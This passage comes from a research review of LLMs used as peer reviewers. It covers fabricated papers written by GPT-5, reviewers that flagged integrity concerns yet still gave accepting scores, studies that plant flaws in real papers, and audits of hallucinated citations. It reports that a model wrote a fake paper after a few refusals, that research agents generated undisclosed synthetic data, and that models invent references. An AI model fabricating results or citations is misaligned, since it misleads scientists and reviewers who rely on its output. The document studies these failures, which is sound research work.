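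At the threshold of 7, the panel accepted the fabricated papers with selected baselines about as often as real ICLR submissions, and those with extraordinary gains about twice as often. In every set-up, 15–18% of the papers scored between the two thresholds. With whole-number scores, each of these would have passed the higher threshold if one of the three models had given it one more point.

### What the strategies changed

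The gap between extraordinary gains and selected baselines is 35 percentage points at the higher threshold. With 100 independent papers in each group, the standard error would be about 6.6 points. The actual standard error is somewhat larger because four papers on one topic are not fully independent, but the gap is still too wide for sampling noise to explain. The difference between polish and the flawed proof is under 9 points and may be due to chance.

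Jiang and colleagues did not test fabricated papers that GPT-5 wrote without a strategy, so their experiment cannot show how much any strategy added. If the panel would have accepted 30% of such papers, selecting baselines made almost no difference; if it would have accepted 50%, selecting baselines lowered the acceptance rate. The experiment does show how often the panel accepted fabricated papers of each kind, and that it accepted those reporting large gains most often.

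Large gains also differ from the wording effects in the rewriting experiments, which changed the emphasis but kept the results the same. In the invented papers the results themselves were better, and a reviewer who believes the numbers in a table should prefer a method that wins by more. The mistake was believing the numbers, and a reviewer who has only the manuscript can find that hard to avoid.

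Two of the strategies, flawed proofs and tables without variance, left defects that a careful reader could find in the text. Papers with these defects had the two lowest acceptance rates. The models may have detected the defects, or a theorem or flattering table may simply raise acceptance rates less than a claim of a huge improvement does. A control group, which the experiment lacked, would also help to distinguish these explanations.

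### Reviewers that raised a concern and accepted anyway

GPT-5 checked the reviews for integrity concerns, meaning remarks that results may be invented, implausible or unsupported. In most set-ups, around two thirds of the papers received no such remark from any of the three reviewers.

When a reviewer raised a concern, it often still gave the paper an accepting score, which Jiang and colleagues call concern-acceptance conflict. They report how often this happened as a percentage for each model and strategy. Nearly all of these percentages match whole numbers of papers, out of 85 to 88 per set-up. The approximate totals in the table are calculated from these percentages.

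| Reviewer | Share of papers with a concern, by strategy | Share of those with an accepting score, by strategy | Approximate total over all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 26% to 51% | 26% to 52% | 61 of 179 (34%) |
| o4-mini | 2% to 8% | 50% to 100% | 22 of 27 (81%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% to 8% | 0% to 75% | 11 of 22 (50%) |

In the original results, o4-mini had a conflict rate of 100% under three of the set-ups, but those rates come from only two, four and five papers. The o3 model gave accepting scores to about a third of the papers whose integrity it had questioned, and this rate has a much firmer basis.

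Jiang and colleagues do not report how often o3 accepted the papers it had no concerns about, so we can't tell whether a third is a lot. If o3 accepted 70% of those papers, a concern roughly halved a paper's chances, but if it accepted 35%, a concern made almost no difference. o4-mini gave many papers a 7 or more, so a high conflict rate for that model may mostly reflect generous scoring.

Some of these cases may not be contradictions. A reviewer can write that an improvement looks surprisingly large, ask for an explanation, and still recommend the paper because they expect to get one. Human reviewers do this regularly, and it is reasonable when someone reads the reply before deciding. In this experiment, however, the score alone determined the decision.

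Averaging the scores creates a second kind of conflict, between reviewers. If o3 suspects fabrication and gives a 5, while the other two models notice nothing and give an 8 each, the average is 7 and the panel accepts the paper. The other two models also added very little to detection. Of the roughly 192 papers that at least one reviewer flagged, o3 alone accounts for 179.

### Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication

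Jiang and colleagues tried prompting the reviewers to check for fabrication. Besides writing the usual review, the model had to label the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication and quote the lines that led it to that label. The share of papers for which at least one reviewer raised a concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%. But the acceptance rate also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0% at the higher threshold and from 37.0% to 58.0% at the lower one.

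The test set for the remedies held 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ICLR 2025 submissions. The acceptance rates must cover all 100 papers, since 37% of 50 is not a whole number, and the results aren't broken down by group. Some of the additional acceptances may have gone to real papers that deserved them, so the results don't show that the integrity check raised the acceptance of fabricated papers from 28% to 44%.

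If reviewers raised concerns about 86 of 100 papers and only 50 were fabricated, they also raised concerns about at least 36 of the 50 real papers, or 72%. A concern is therefore weak evidence that a paper is fabricated.

The 28.0% baseline is puzzlingly low. In the main experiment, fabricated papers had an average acceptance rate of 47%, and the threshold was set to accept about 32% of real ones, so an equal mix should have a rate near 40%. Sampling noise would not usually produce a gap this large, so the 100 papers may have been unusual. The before-and-after comparison is therefore safer to rely on than either rate alone.

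The labels allow a cleaner test because Jiang and colleagues report them separately for fabricated and real papers. In another version, the models wrote no review and only had to detect fabrication.

| Model | Task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and label | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3 | Label only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini | Review and label | 0% | 8% | 46% |
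| o4-mini | Label only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and label | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Label only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, with a standard error of 5 points on 100 papers, so only o3's 67% is clearly better than chance. When o3 was asked only to look for fabrication, it flagged almost every paper, including 42 of the 50 real ones. GPT-4.1, by contrast, flagged no papers when it also had to write a review.

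Even the 67% may reflect an ability to recognise machine writing rather than unsupported results. GPT-5 wrote all the fabricated papers, and they differed from the real submissions in style as well as substance. The *BadScientist* project page describes the added task as detecting "AI-generated content", while the current version of the paper reports the same numbers but describes the task as detecting fabricated or unsupported content. A model that relied on signs of machine writing could reach 67% without examining any results, but it would fail on a fabricated paper written by a person.

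### What the bound on panel error leaves out

Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on how often a panel's decision is wrong. Let *M* be the number of reviewers, σ the standard deviation of one reviewer's score, and γ the distance between the panel's expected score and the threshold. On a scale from 1 to 10, where scores can differ by up to 9 points, and with equal weights and variances, their result is

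P(wrong decision) ≤ exp(−*M*γ² / (2σ² + 6γ))

The limit on how often the panel errs is lower when there are more reviewers or when a paper's expected score is farther from the threshold. With only three reviewers, the limit is very loose. If the standard deviation is 1 and the expected score is one point from the threshold, the limit is 69%, but the actual error rate would be about 4% if the noise were independent and normally distributed.

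The more serious problem is that the proof defines the correct decision as the one the panel would reach if it could average away the randomness in its own scores, regardless of the paper's quality. If all three models would give a fabricated paper an 8 every time, the panel's expected score is 8, so accepting the paper counts as correct and the probability of error is zero.

For that narrow purpose, assuming independent reviewers is reasonable, because three models run separately on the same paper have separate random noise. Jiang and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that reviewers evaluate papers without coordinating, but people or models can make the same mistake without communicating. Their simulation doesn't test the assumption either, because it generated 5,000 artificial papers with reviewers that were already independent. It only confirms the algebra under that assumption.

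To see what shared mistakes do, one has to measure error from the paper's true quality. The arithmetic is the same as for averaging correlated scores. If each reviewer's error has variance *s*² across papers and any two reviewers' errors have correlation *r*, the error of the average has

variance = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*M*)

If the correlation between reviewers' errors is *r* = 0.5, an illustrative value, averaging three reviewers' scores leaves 0.67 of one reviewer's error variance, compared with 0.33 if their errors were independent. Averaging does not reduce a bias that the models share. If each of the three overrates fabricated papers by two points on average, their mean score will also be two points too high on average.

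An *r* of 0.5 is plausible. The agreement between AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues call a hivemind effect may partly reflect real quality, but two studies of other tasks could isolate the errors because they had trusted answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

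Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Together, the nine models' answers were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

Both results give reason to doubt that replacing two of the *BadScientist* panel's three OpenAI models with competitors' models would solve the problem of shared errors, although neither task is paper reviewing, where models might share more or fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap, but on the benchmark where the three strong models did best, the mixed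 panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than theirs.

### Newer models and other invented papers

Jiang and colleagues deliberately excluded literature search, code execution and inspection of artifacts, so their results apply to text-only reviewers. They describe the absence of human oversight as a controlled worst case. No human reviewers read the fabricated papers, so the experiment can't show that LLM reviewers are easier to fool than people. The lower threshold can't substitute for human reviewers. Humans accepted about half of the real submissions that scored 6.667 or more, but a fabricated paper with the same score does not have the same chance of acceptance, because the agent wrote it to look good, while the calibration papers had real work behind them.

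The models are also out of date. Within this panel, o3 raised concerns several times as often as the other two, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a similar spread among newer systems. With one prompt, three frontier models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of planted errors they detected. An acceptance rate from o4-mini and GPT-4.1 is therefore weak evidence of how a current reviewer would perform. The models that write fabricated papers have also improved, so one can't assume that acceptance rates have fallen.

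In one small test, however, a 2026 model reviewed an invented paper harshly. The blog post *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026) describes how its author, at the University of Virginia, got Claude Opus 4.6 to fabricate a machine-learning paper after a few refusals. The paper claimed to infer how proteins fold from measurements of gene activity, which don't contain that information. It had professional figures, a theorem, 35 real references that didn't fit their contexts, and a link to code that didn't exist. When asked for a NeurIPS review in a new conversation, the same model rated the paper 2 out of 10 and recommended a strong reject.

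Several of Claude's objections as a reviewer concern features that were associated with high acceptance in *BadScientist*. Claude objected that the method beat every baseline on every metric by 5 to 8 points, without error bars, and it counted 11 phrases such as "definitively proves". It also reported that the code link was dead, so it may have had web access.

This is one review of one deliberately absurd paper. Anyone who knows the biology can reject its central claim from the abstract. GPT-5's topics were plausible, and the only false statement in a fabricated paper on a plausible topic may be that the experiments took place. Given the blog post, a current model can probably reject nonsense, but that is easier than detecting a plausible fabrication.

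Journals have accepted nonsense too. In Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream*, a guest author describes submitting an AI-generated article about the effect of mathematics education on unborn children. The journal accepted it within ten days, subject to minor changes, and pressed for payment. A journal that behaves like this may not have had anyone read the article, so its decision doesn't show what human reviewers can detect.

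### Letting a concern block acceptance

If reviewers raise concerns about a paper but still recommend accepting it, a conference could stop relying on the score alone to decide. Jiang and colleagues propose that a paper flagged for an integrity concern should not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. They also want a person to look at every flagged paper and authors to be able to respond and appeal.

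The rule would make a reviewer's written concern count even when its score doesn't reflect it, and would prevent two generous reviewers from outvoting a suspicious one. It can't stop papers that no reviewer suspects. Among the papers that claimed extraordinary gains, 67.0% were accepted at the higher threshold and 39.5% drew a concern. Even if all the papers that drew a concern were among those accepted, more than a quarter of the papers would still get through. For the papers that combined all five strategies, the two figures are almost equal, so in the best case the rule would let almost none of them through.

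The harm done by flagging depends on how many honest papers are flagged and how rare fabrication is. ICLR 2026 had 19,525 valid submissions (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*). If, for illustration, 1% of them were fabricated and a reviewer flagged papers at the same rates as o3, the best detector in the experiment, it would catch about 160 of the 195 fabricated papers and flag about 8,700 honest ones. Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged papers would be fabricated. If 10% of the submissions were fabricated, that would rise to only about 17 in 100.

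Even a much better detector could produce hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) makes this point about software that detects AI-written text. Jiang and colleagues warn that the burden could fall more heavily on authors with unusually strong results, novel claims or a non-native style. Burdening the first two groups would be especially perverse, since a conference exists partly to find such work.

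Senior reviewers would also have to clear thousands of flags, most of them false, and people in that position tend to start approving without looking. In a theoretical model by Liu and colleagues, reviewers check carefully only while they value accuracy more than the time they would save by not checking, and a heavier load can lead them to stop. The model uses illustrative numbers, but it describes a plausible way for a mandatory override to become a formality.

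Authors who use research agents may submit invented results without knowing it, so a flag does not imply that somebody lied. SciIntegrity-Bench, a test described in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), puts such agents in 33 situations where they can finish the task only through misconduct. Removing the pressure to finish reduced undisclosed fabrication, but the agents still generated synthetic data. An author who unknowingly submits invented results needs to be told about the problem without being accused.

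Jiang and colleagues therefore say that a flag should prompt further checking and should not count as an accusation. This makes false alarms less harmful to authors but doesn't reduce their number. It would help to block a paper only when the reviewer names a specific result and a reason to doubt it, because a senior reviewer can then ask for that experiment's logs. The senior reviewer can't check a general remark that the gains look too good, and an honest author can't answer it.

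## Experiments that plant flaws in real papers

Weak papers usually report real experiments, but one step of the argument fails. For example, the conclusion is broader than the results allow, or the abstract gives a number that a table contradicts. Experimenters can imitate this by inserting an error, called a planted flaw, into a real paper. The flaw breaks one link between the paper's evidence and its conclusions but leaves the prose fluent. The experimenters then compare an LLM reviewer's responses to the original and altered versions.

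In these experiments, a good reviewer should be harsher on the version of a paper with the planted flaw, and can identify that version only by following the argument from the results to the conclusions. In the rewriting experiments, a good reviewer would have given both versions much the same score.

### Breaking one link in the argument

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, define soundness by dividing what they call a paper's research logic into four levels. The method produces the results, the results support the conclusions, and the conclusions support the findings, which are the claimed contributions. A finding is sound only if every conclusion under it is sound and the conclusions together are enough to establish it, and the same rule connects conclusions to results. A result is sound if the method follows good practice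 and could plausibly have produced it. Judging the method takes knowledge of the field, but a reader can check the links above it from the paper alone, so Dycke and Gurevych break those links.

They sampled 138 papers accepted at ACL, EMNLP, NeurIPS and ICLR, large conferences on language processing and machine learning, and kept the 133 that reported empirical findings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted the research logic of each paper and then damaged it at one level at a time:

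- For findings, it presented a correlation as a cause, reversed cause and effect, or dropped a condition.
- For conclusions, it added a result that the experiments had not produced.
- For results, it weakened or negated a result that a conclusion needed.

The model then edited the matching sentences, captions and table cells, usually in two or three places. This gave 391 flawed versions.

Even a harmless edit can change an LLM's review, so Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with no new flaw. In some, they switched sentences between active and passive voice or between American and British spelling. In others, they added small language errors or changed the layout. A reviewer passes the test only if the flaws change its reviews more than these edits do.

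One of the papers describes MFT, a method for training language models to solve mathematics problems, and reports a 5% increase in accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In the flawed version, the sentence also claims "an even greater improvement of 7%", which no experiment in the paper produced. Nothing in the paper contradicts this claim, so a reviewer can find the flaw only by comparing the accuracy with and without MFT in every reported setting and seeing that no gain matches the 7%. Dycke and Gurevych had removed the appendices because long inputs caused errors, so a charitable reviewer might also suppose that the result is in the appendix.

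Other flaws take fewer comparisons to detect. In a paper on ChatGPT's answers to personality tests, the model planting the flaws changed a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. If a conclusion still depends on the higher value, a reviewer only has to compare that conclusion with one table cell.

### Reviews that hardly changed

Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve set-ups. Most were prompted models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models), with or without the conference's reviewing guidelines. They also tested TreeReviewer, in which several copies of a model split the work, and two models fine-tuned on existing reviews. For each edited paper, they measured how three things changed from the review of the original to the review of the edited version: the number of comments on the research logic, the share of positive statements, and the score. Flaws should lead to more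 comments on the logic, less praise and a lower score.

None of the twelve set-ups showed a significant difference between flaws and harmless edits on any of the three measures. The closest result on the score was GPT-4.1's, with a p-value of 0.058 that rose to 0.38 after correction for multiple tests. Dycke and Gurevych also simulated a reviewer that mentions every flaw and lowers its score each time. This reviewer showed clear differences on all three measures, so the method works for a reviewer that catches every flaw.

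They ranked the set-ups by the size of the difference, measured in multiples of the standard deviation that harmless edits produce. The simulated reviewer had a value of 1.70, while the real ones ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 and averaged 0.06. Because the measure ignores direction, chance alone produces values above zero. With this many versions, reviewers unaffected by flaws would average roughly 0.04 to 0.05, so the real reviewers' average is barely above chance.

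However, the experiment could easily have missed a reviewer that catches some flaws. The average change in score is the share of flaws noticed multiplied by the average reduction when the reviewer notices one. Suppose a reviewer notices a fifth of the flaws and takes off half a point each time. The average change is then 0.1 points. If two reviews of an unchanged paper typically differ by 0.7 points, as in the earlier calculation for repeated reviews, the standard error is about

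0.7 × √(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.05

A gap of two standard errors would often fail to reach significance after the correction. So the null result rules out that the reviewers catch most flaws and mark papers down for them, but they could still be catching perhaps 20%.

Dycke and Gurevych also measured the noise in the reviews by comparing, for a sample of 48 papers, the statements in the original's review with those in the review of a harmlessly edited version. Depending on the set-up, only 27% to 57% of the distinct statements in a pair of reviews appeared in both. The edits to spelling or layout may have changed much of the criticism, or the model might have written a different review even without them.

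### Whether the flaws deserved a mention

An LLM reviewer that doesn't mention a planted flaw has not clearly failed if people disagree about whether the flaw matters. Three researchers in language processing examined 92 of the flawed versions. They judged that 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness and 91% were plausible, using a majority vote where several people judged the same version. But they often disagreed about soundness. Their agreement score was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this means that two people gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Some disagreements concerned edits as small as inserting the word "significant".

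Dycke and Gurevych's result is good evidence about how models current in mid-2025 handle small flaws in otherwise sound papers. Their argument that a reviewer unaffected by flaws in this controlled setting will also fail on real papers goes too far. A reviewer could overlook an extra 7% in one sentence and still object to a missing control group, because a missing control group affects the whole paper.

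Planted flaws can also be too easy to detect. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people rate 50 of the contradictions that a model inserted into papers for their benchmark. The raters found that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A reviewer might catch a flaw by noticing the poor fit, without comparing the claim with the evidence. Teo and colleagues point out that this makes the test easier, so it can't excuse the systems that did badly. It also makes high detection rates less impressive. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) tried to avoid such giveaways in 713 paper-error pairs, each with an inserted error that invalidates a key claim.

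Withdrawn papers avoid the problem, since their authors made the mistakes themselves and later described them. Teo and colleagues tested four reviewing systems, including their own, on a collection of these papers called WithdrarXiv-Check. They ran their own system without web search, which might have found the withdrawal notices. Their system matched the authors' stated reason for withdrawal in 16% of cases, and the others did so in 2% to 9%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 211 papers. When a similar concern also counted as a match, the rates were 26% for their system and 5% to 18% for the others.

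The looser rule is sometimes fairer. One paper was withdrawn over a flaw in Lemma 9, and the review had called that lemma's proof unconvincing without naming the flaw. But a review that doubts enough lemmas will include the flawed one by luck. These papers come mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, where errors may be harder to find than in a machine-learning paper, so part of the gap between real and planted errors may be due to the subject.

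The reviewer's task also matters. Dycke and Gurevych cite a detection rate of about 40% for GPT-4o-mini from Zhang and Abernethy, who compiled the withdrawn papers and asked models specifically to look for errors. Dycke and Gurevych think that catching many of the errors in such tests takes recall more than reasoning. For example, a model can spot a wrong version of a standard formula because it has seen the right one many times.

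### Detection rates for newer models

The most direct follow-up uses Dycke and Gurevych's own flaws. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested LLM reviewers on 115 of the flawed papers and counted a flaw as detected if the review mentioned it among the weaknesses. Three reviewing systems built on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, detected 15% to 21% of the flaws. ProReviewer, a much smaller model that Fang and colleagues trained to log a paper's claims and check them against the evidence, detected 27%. The large model did worst on distorted findings, catching only about 10% of them, while ProReviewer caught 24%. These rates are better than the null result suggested, but even ProReviewer missed about three quarters of the flaws, and Fang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate.

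Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, addressed a weakness of the earlier tests by verifying that each error was detectable. He planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026 and left the evidence contradicting them in place. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary reviewing prompt and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check numbers and figures.

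Detection rates differed widely by type of error. With the ordinary prompt and text alone, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as the claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", which a reader can recognize as wrong from that sentence alone. Neither model found any reversed trends, where the text reports that accuracy falls but the tables show it rising. Averaging these rates hides the main weakness, which is comparing distant parts of a paper. Both models are now old, so their rates are best treated as historical.

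Stronger models do better at such comparisons. Teo and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers, sorted by how many steps of the argument separate the altered statement from a main claim. Their system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4 and reads the paper in three passes before writing a review, found over 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim, about four times the rate of the next-best system. Detection fell with distance from the main claims. Replacing the GPT model in an older system with the same Claude model also raised detection considerably, so the new system's design accounts for only part of the gain. A contradiction counted as found if any of four reviews mentioned it, which raises every system's detection rate.

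The newest test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, plants 357 errors in 15 machine-learning and 15 astrophysics preprints, all posted after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The errors involve mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems such as a mismatch between methods and results. Each model reviewed the papers under two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and a 978-line prompt describing what to check. The table gives the percentage of errors found.

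| Reviewer | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 36.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 | 51.1 | 11.9 | 37.3 |

The best models have therefore become much better at finding errors of this kind. GPT-5.5 found most of them even when the prompt did not mention errors. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a recent model, missed nearly nine in ten with the short prompt. Two smaller open models trained for reviewing or error detection found under 3% in both fields.

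A reviewer can raise its detection rate by complaining about everything, so the experimenters also collected the problems that each system reported in the unaltered papers. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 reported 131 problems in the 15 machine-learning papers, and a panel of models judged 12 of them clearly false. With the detailed prompt, it found more of the planted errors but reported only 69 problems in the unaltered papers, of which 9 were clearly false. Its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13% only because the total number of reports fell by a larger proportion than the number of false ones. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, the panel rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

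These figures have margins of error of typically 5 to 9 percentage points either way, because each field has only 15 papers. Models inserted the errors and judged the detections, and a person checked the detection verdicts for only one paper. Comparing the results with the 27% from *ProReviewer* doesn't show progress, because the errors differ, the least severe ones include typos, and Fang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 or a Claude model on the faulty-reasoning papers.

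### Flaws that need more than the text

A text-only reviewer cannot catch a claim that only a figure contradicts. Alharbi included nine errors of this type and gave the models the figures in one condition, but neither model reliably checked any of the nine against the image. Overall, the odds of finding an error were about 1.5 times as high with text alone as with figures. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received.

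In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt found 18% of the planted misquoted citations, compared with 76% of the mathematical errors. SKEPTHICAL, a system the experimenters built to always retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47% of the misquoted citations. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 found 58% without retrieving anything, and SKEPTHICAL did no better. More of the machine learning errors involved well-known methods, and the models seem to have learned that literature in training. Retrieval helps in fields that a model learned less about in training, so a reviewer that reads only the submitted text is least reliable there.

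Claude Opus 4.7 also ran as an agent that could execute code and fetch papers, but access to these tools did not by itself improve error detection. With the short prompt, it read the PDF and replied, and found fewer errors in both fields than in a single call without tools. With the detailed prompt, it wrote Python scripts for the astrophysics papers and detected 91% of the numerical errors in them, up from 79% in a single call, but it still never fetched a cited paper.

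### Finding a flaw and lowering the score

A detected flaw can still have no effect on the outcome. Some of the missed flaws that Fang and colleagues analysed were in ProReviewer's log but not in its final review. A count based on the review wrongly classes these as detection failures. Human reviewers also leave out flaws they have found, often with good reason, because listing every slip makes the serious objections harder to see.

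Reviewers may notice a flaw without lowering the score. Jiang and colleagues found that some reviewers questioned the integrity of a fabricated paper and still gave it an accepting score. There is much less evidence for real papers. Dycke and Gurevych measured scores, but their reviewers may have noticed too few flaws to change the average score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* covers the strongest models but measures only whether they detect flaws. High detection rates therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 would score a flawed paper lower than the sound original.

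In Alharbi's study, human reviewers gave unaltered papers an average of 3.4 if he classed them as clear rejections and 6.8 if he classed them as clear acceptances. His two models, given only the text, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. A model whose scores barely distinguish these groups is unlikely to lower a paper's score much for one contradiction, even if its review mentions it. Newer models may use the scale better, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the confidence experiment.

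Some planted flaws should not change a reviewer's score. The MFT paper would lose nothing of substance if the sentence about 7% were deleted, so a reviewer who asks for the correction and keeps the score has acted sensibly. Another of Alharbi's planted errors is a claim that training and evaluation used the same data, which would make the reported accuracy nearly worthless. Averaging the score changes for these two flaws would make a good reviewer look inattentive.

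A better experiment would record how serious experts think each flaw is, whether the review mentions it, and how far the score falls below the original paper's over repeated reviews. A reviewer that responds to evidence would lower its score most for the serious flaws it had mentioned. The altered papers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* would need some changes, because each contains up to four errors of different severity and nobody could tell which one changed the score.

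## Invented citations and citations that do not support the claim

A reviewer that reads only a paper's text can compare its conclusions with its tables, but can't open the works it cites. A cited work may not exist, or the reference may give the wrong authors, title or year. Even if the reference is correct in every detail, the work may contain nothing that supports the sentence citing it.

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* lists one paper that cites a nonexistent article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", complete with a volume, page numbers and a fake DOI (an article's permanent identifier). Another accepted paper cites a real work on pseudo-labels but credits it to nine people who didn't write it. The protein-folding paper that Claude fabricated for a blog post cited real but irrelevant works.

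Searching a database for the title usually shows whether a cited work exists, and comparing each field of the citation with the database record shows whether the details are right. Someone has to read the work to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

### Why readers let a plausible reference pass

When a language model writes a reference from memory, it fills each field with something likely for the topic. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Each model invented between 14% and 95% of its references.

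Readers who don't look a reference up judge it by whether the title fits, the names are familiar and the link works. Invented references often pass all of these tests. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified the 100 references from NeurIPS and found that 66 were entirely invented and 27 mixed real and false details. One combines a real paper's title with another paper's authors, year and conference. Ansari also reports that every reference had more than one kind of fault, but this finding means little because he gave each reference two codes by design.

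A fabricated citation can be especially misleading when its link works. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 citations in literature reviews it wrote on mental health. Of the 33 fabricated citations that included DOIs, 21 linked to real but unrelated articles. The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Models may fabricate citations more often on topics with less published research, where fewer reviewers know the literature well enough to notice.

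The names in invented references also make them more convincing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that when invented references credit real scientists, those scientists have 69% more publications and 58% more citations than scientists credited in comparable real references. Reviewers are more likely to recognise such names.

However, good imitation can't explain all the failures. The NeurIPS list includes references by "Firstname Lastname and Others" and preprint numbers that end in XXXX. Nobody who read these entries attentively would accept them, so the reviewers probably didn't read them. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 76.7% of the reviewers reported that they don't inspect references thoroughly, and 41.5% of the authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. The survey is small, but the time that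 checking takes would explain why reviewers skip it. The median paper at the major language-processing conferences has 39 references, so a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need well over an hour.

### What the audits counted

Shmatko and colleagues at GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. They published 100 references that people had confirmed as invented or badly corrupted. Their post gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1.1% of those scanned in either case.

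This is a minimum, because the company reported finding hundreds of such references and listed only 100. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers contains at least two likely hallucinated references. They counted only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, and ignored errors in the venue or year. An automated pipeline flagged the references, so the estimate may include some false alarms.

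In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 papers under review and found at least one obvious hallucination in 50 of them. At that rate, about 3,250 of all 19,525 submissions would have one. But ICLR ran its own reference check and desk-rejected (rejected without a full decision on the merits) only 779 submissions for violations of every kind. Some affected papers may have been among the 5,042 that authors withdrew. The 300 may also have been an unusual sample, or GPTZero may have counted errors that the conference let pass.

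Two academic teams checked several years of published papers for invented citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three large conferences on language processing. Xu and colleagues examined eight conferences on AI and computer security. In both studies, software searched for the cited titles and people confirmed the cases it flagged.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the largest biomedical audit in a letter to *The Lancet*. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 whose titles did not appear in any of four large databases.

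| Audit | Papers checked | Papers with at least one such reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 51 or 53 | 1.1% |
| Esau and colleagues | 300 submitted to ICLR 2026 | 50 | 17% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 published at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025 | 295 | 1.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 published at eight conferences, 2020–2025 | 604 | 1.1% |
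| Topaz and colleagues | 2,471,758 biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 2,810 | 0.1% |

Each audit that covers several years found an increase, although the shares aren't comparable between audits because they define a bad reference differently. At the language-processing conferences, the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Xu and colleagues found 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024, so some untraceable references predate the wide use of language models.

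In the biomedical papers, the rate of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277.

The *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues probably missed most of the invented references. According to Practical Neurology, the papers contained 125.6 million references, but the team checked only those with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical literature. An invented article has no PubMed record, so a reference to it can have an identifier only if somebody attached another article's by mistake. Zhao and colleagues, who did not require an identifier, estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations for August 2025 alone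 in PubMed Central, the archive both teams used, which is twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in three years.

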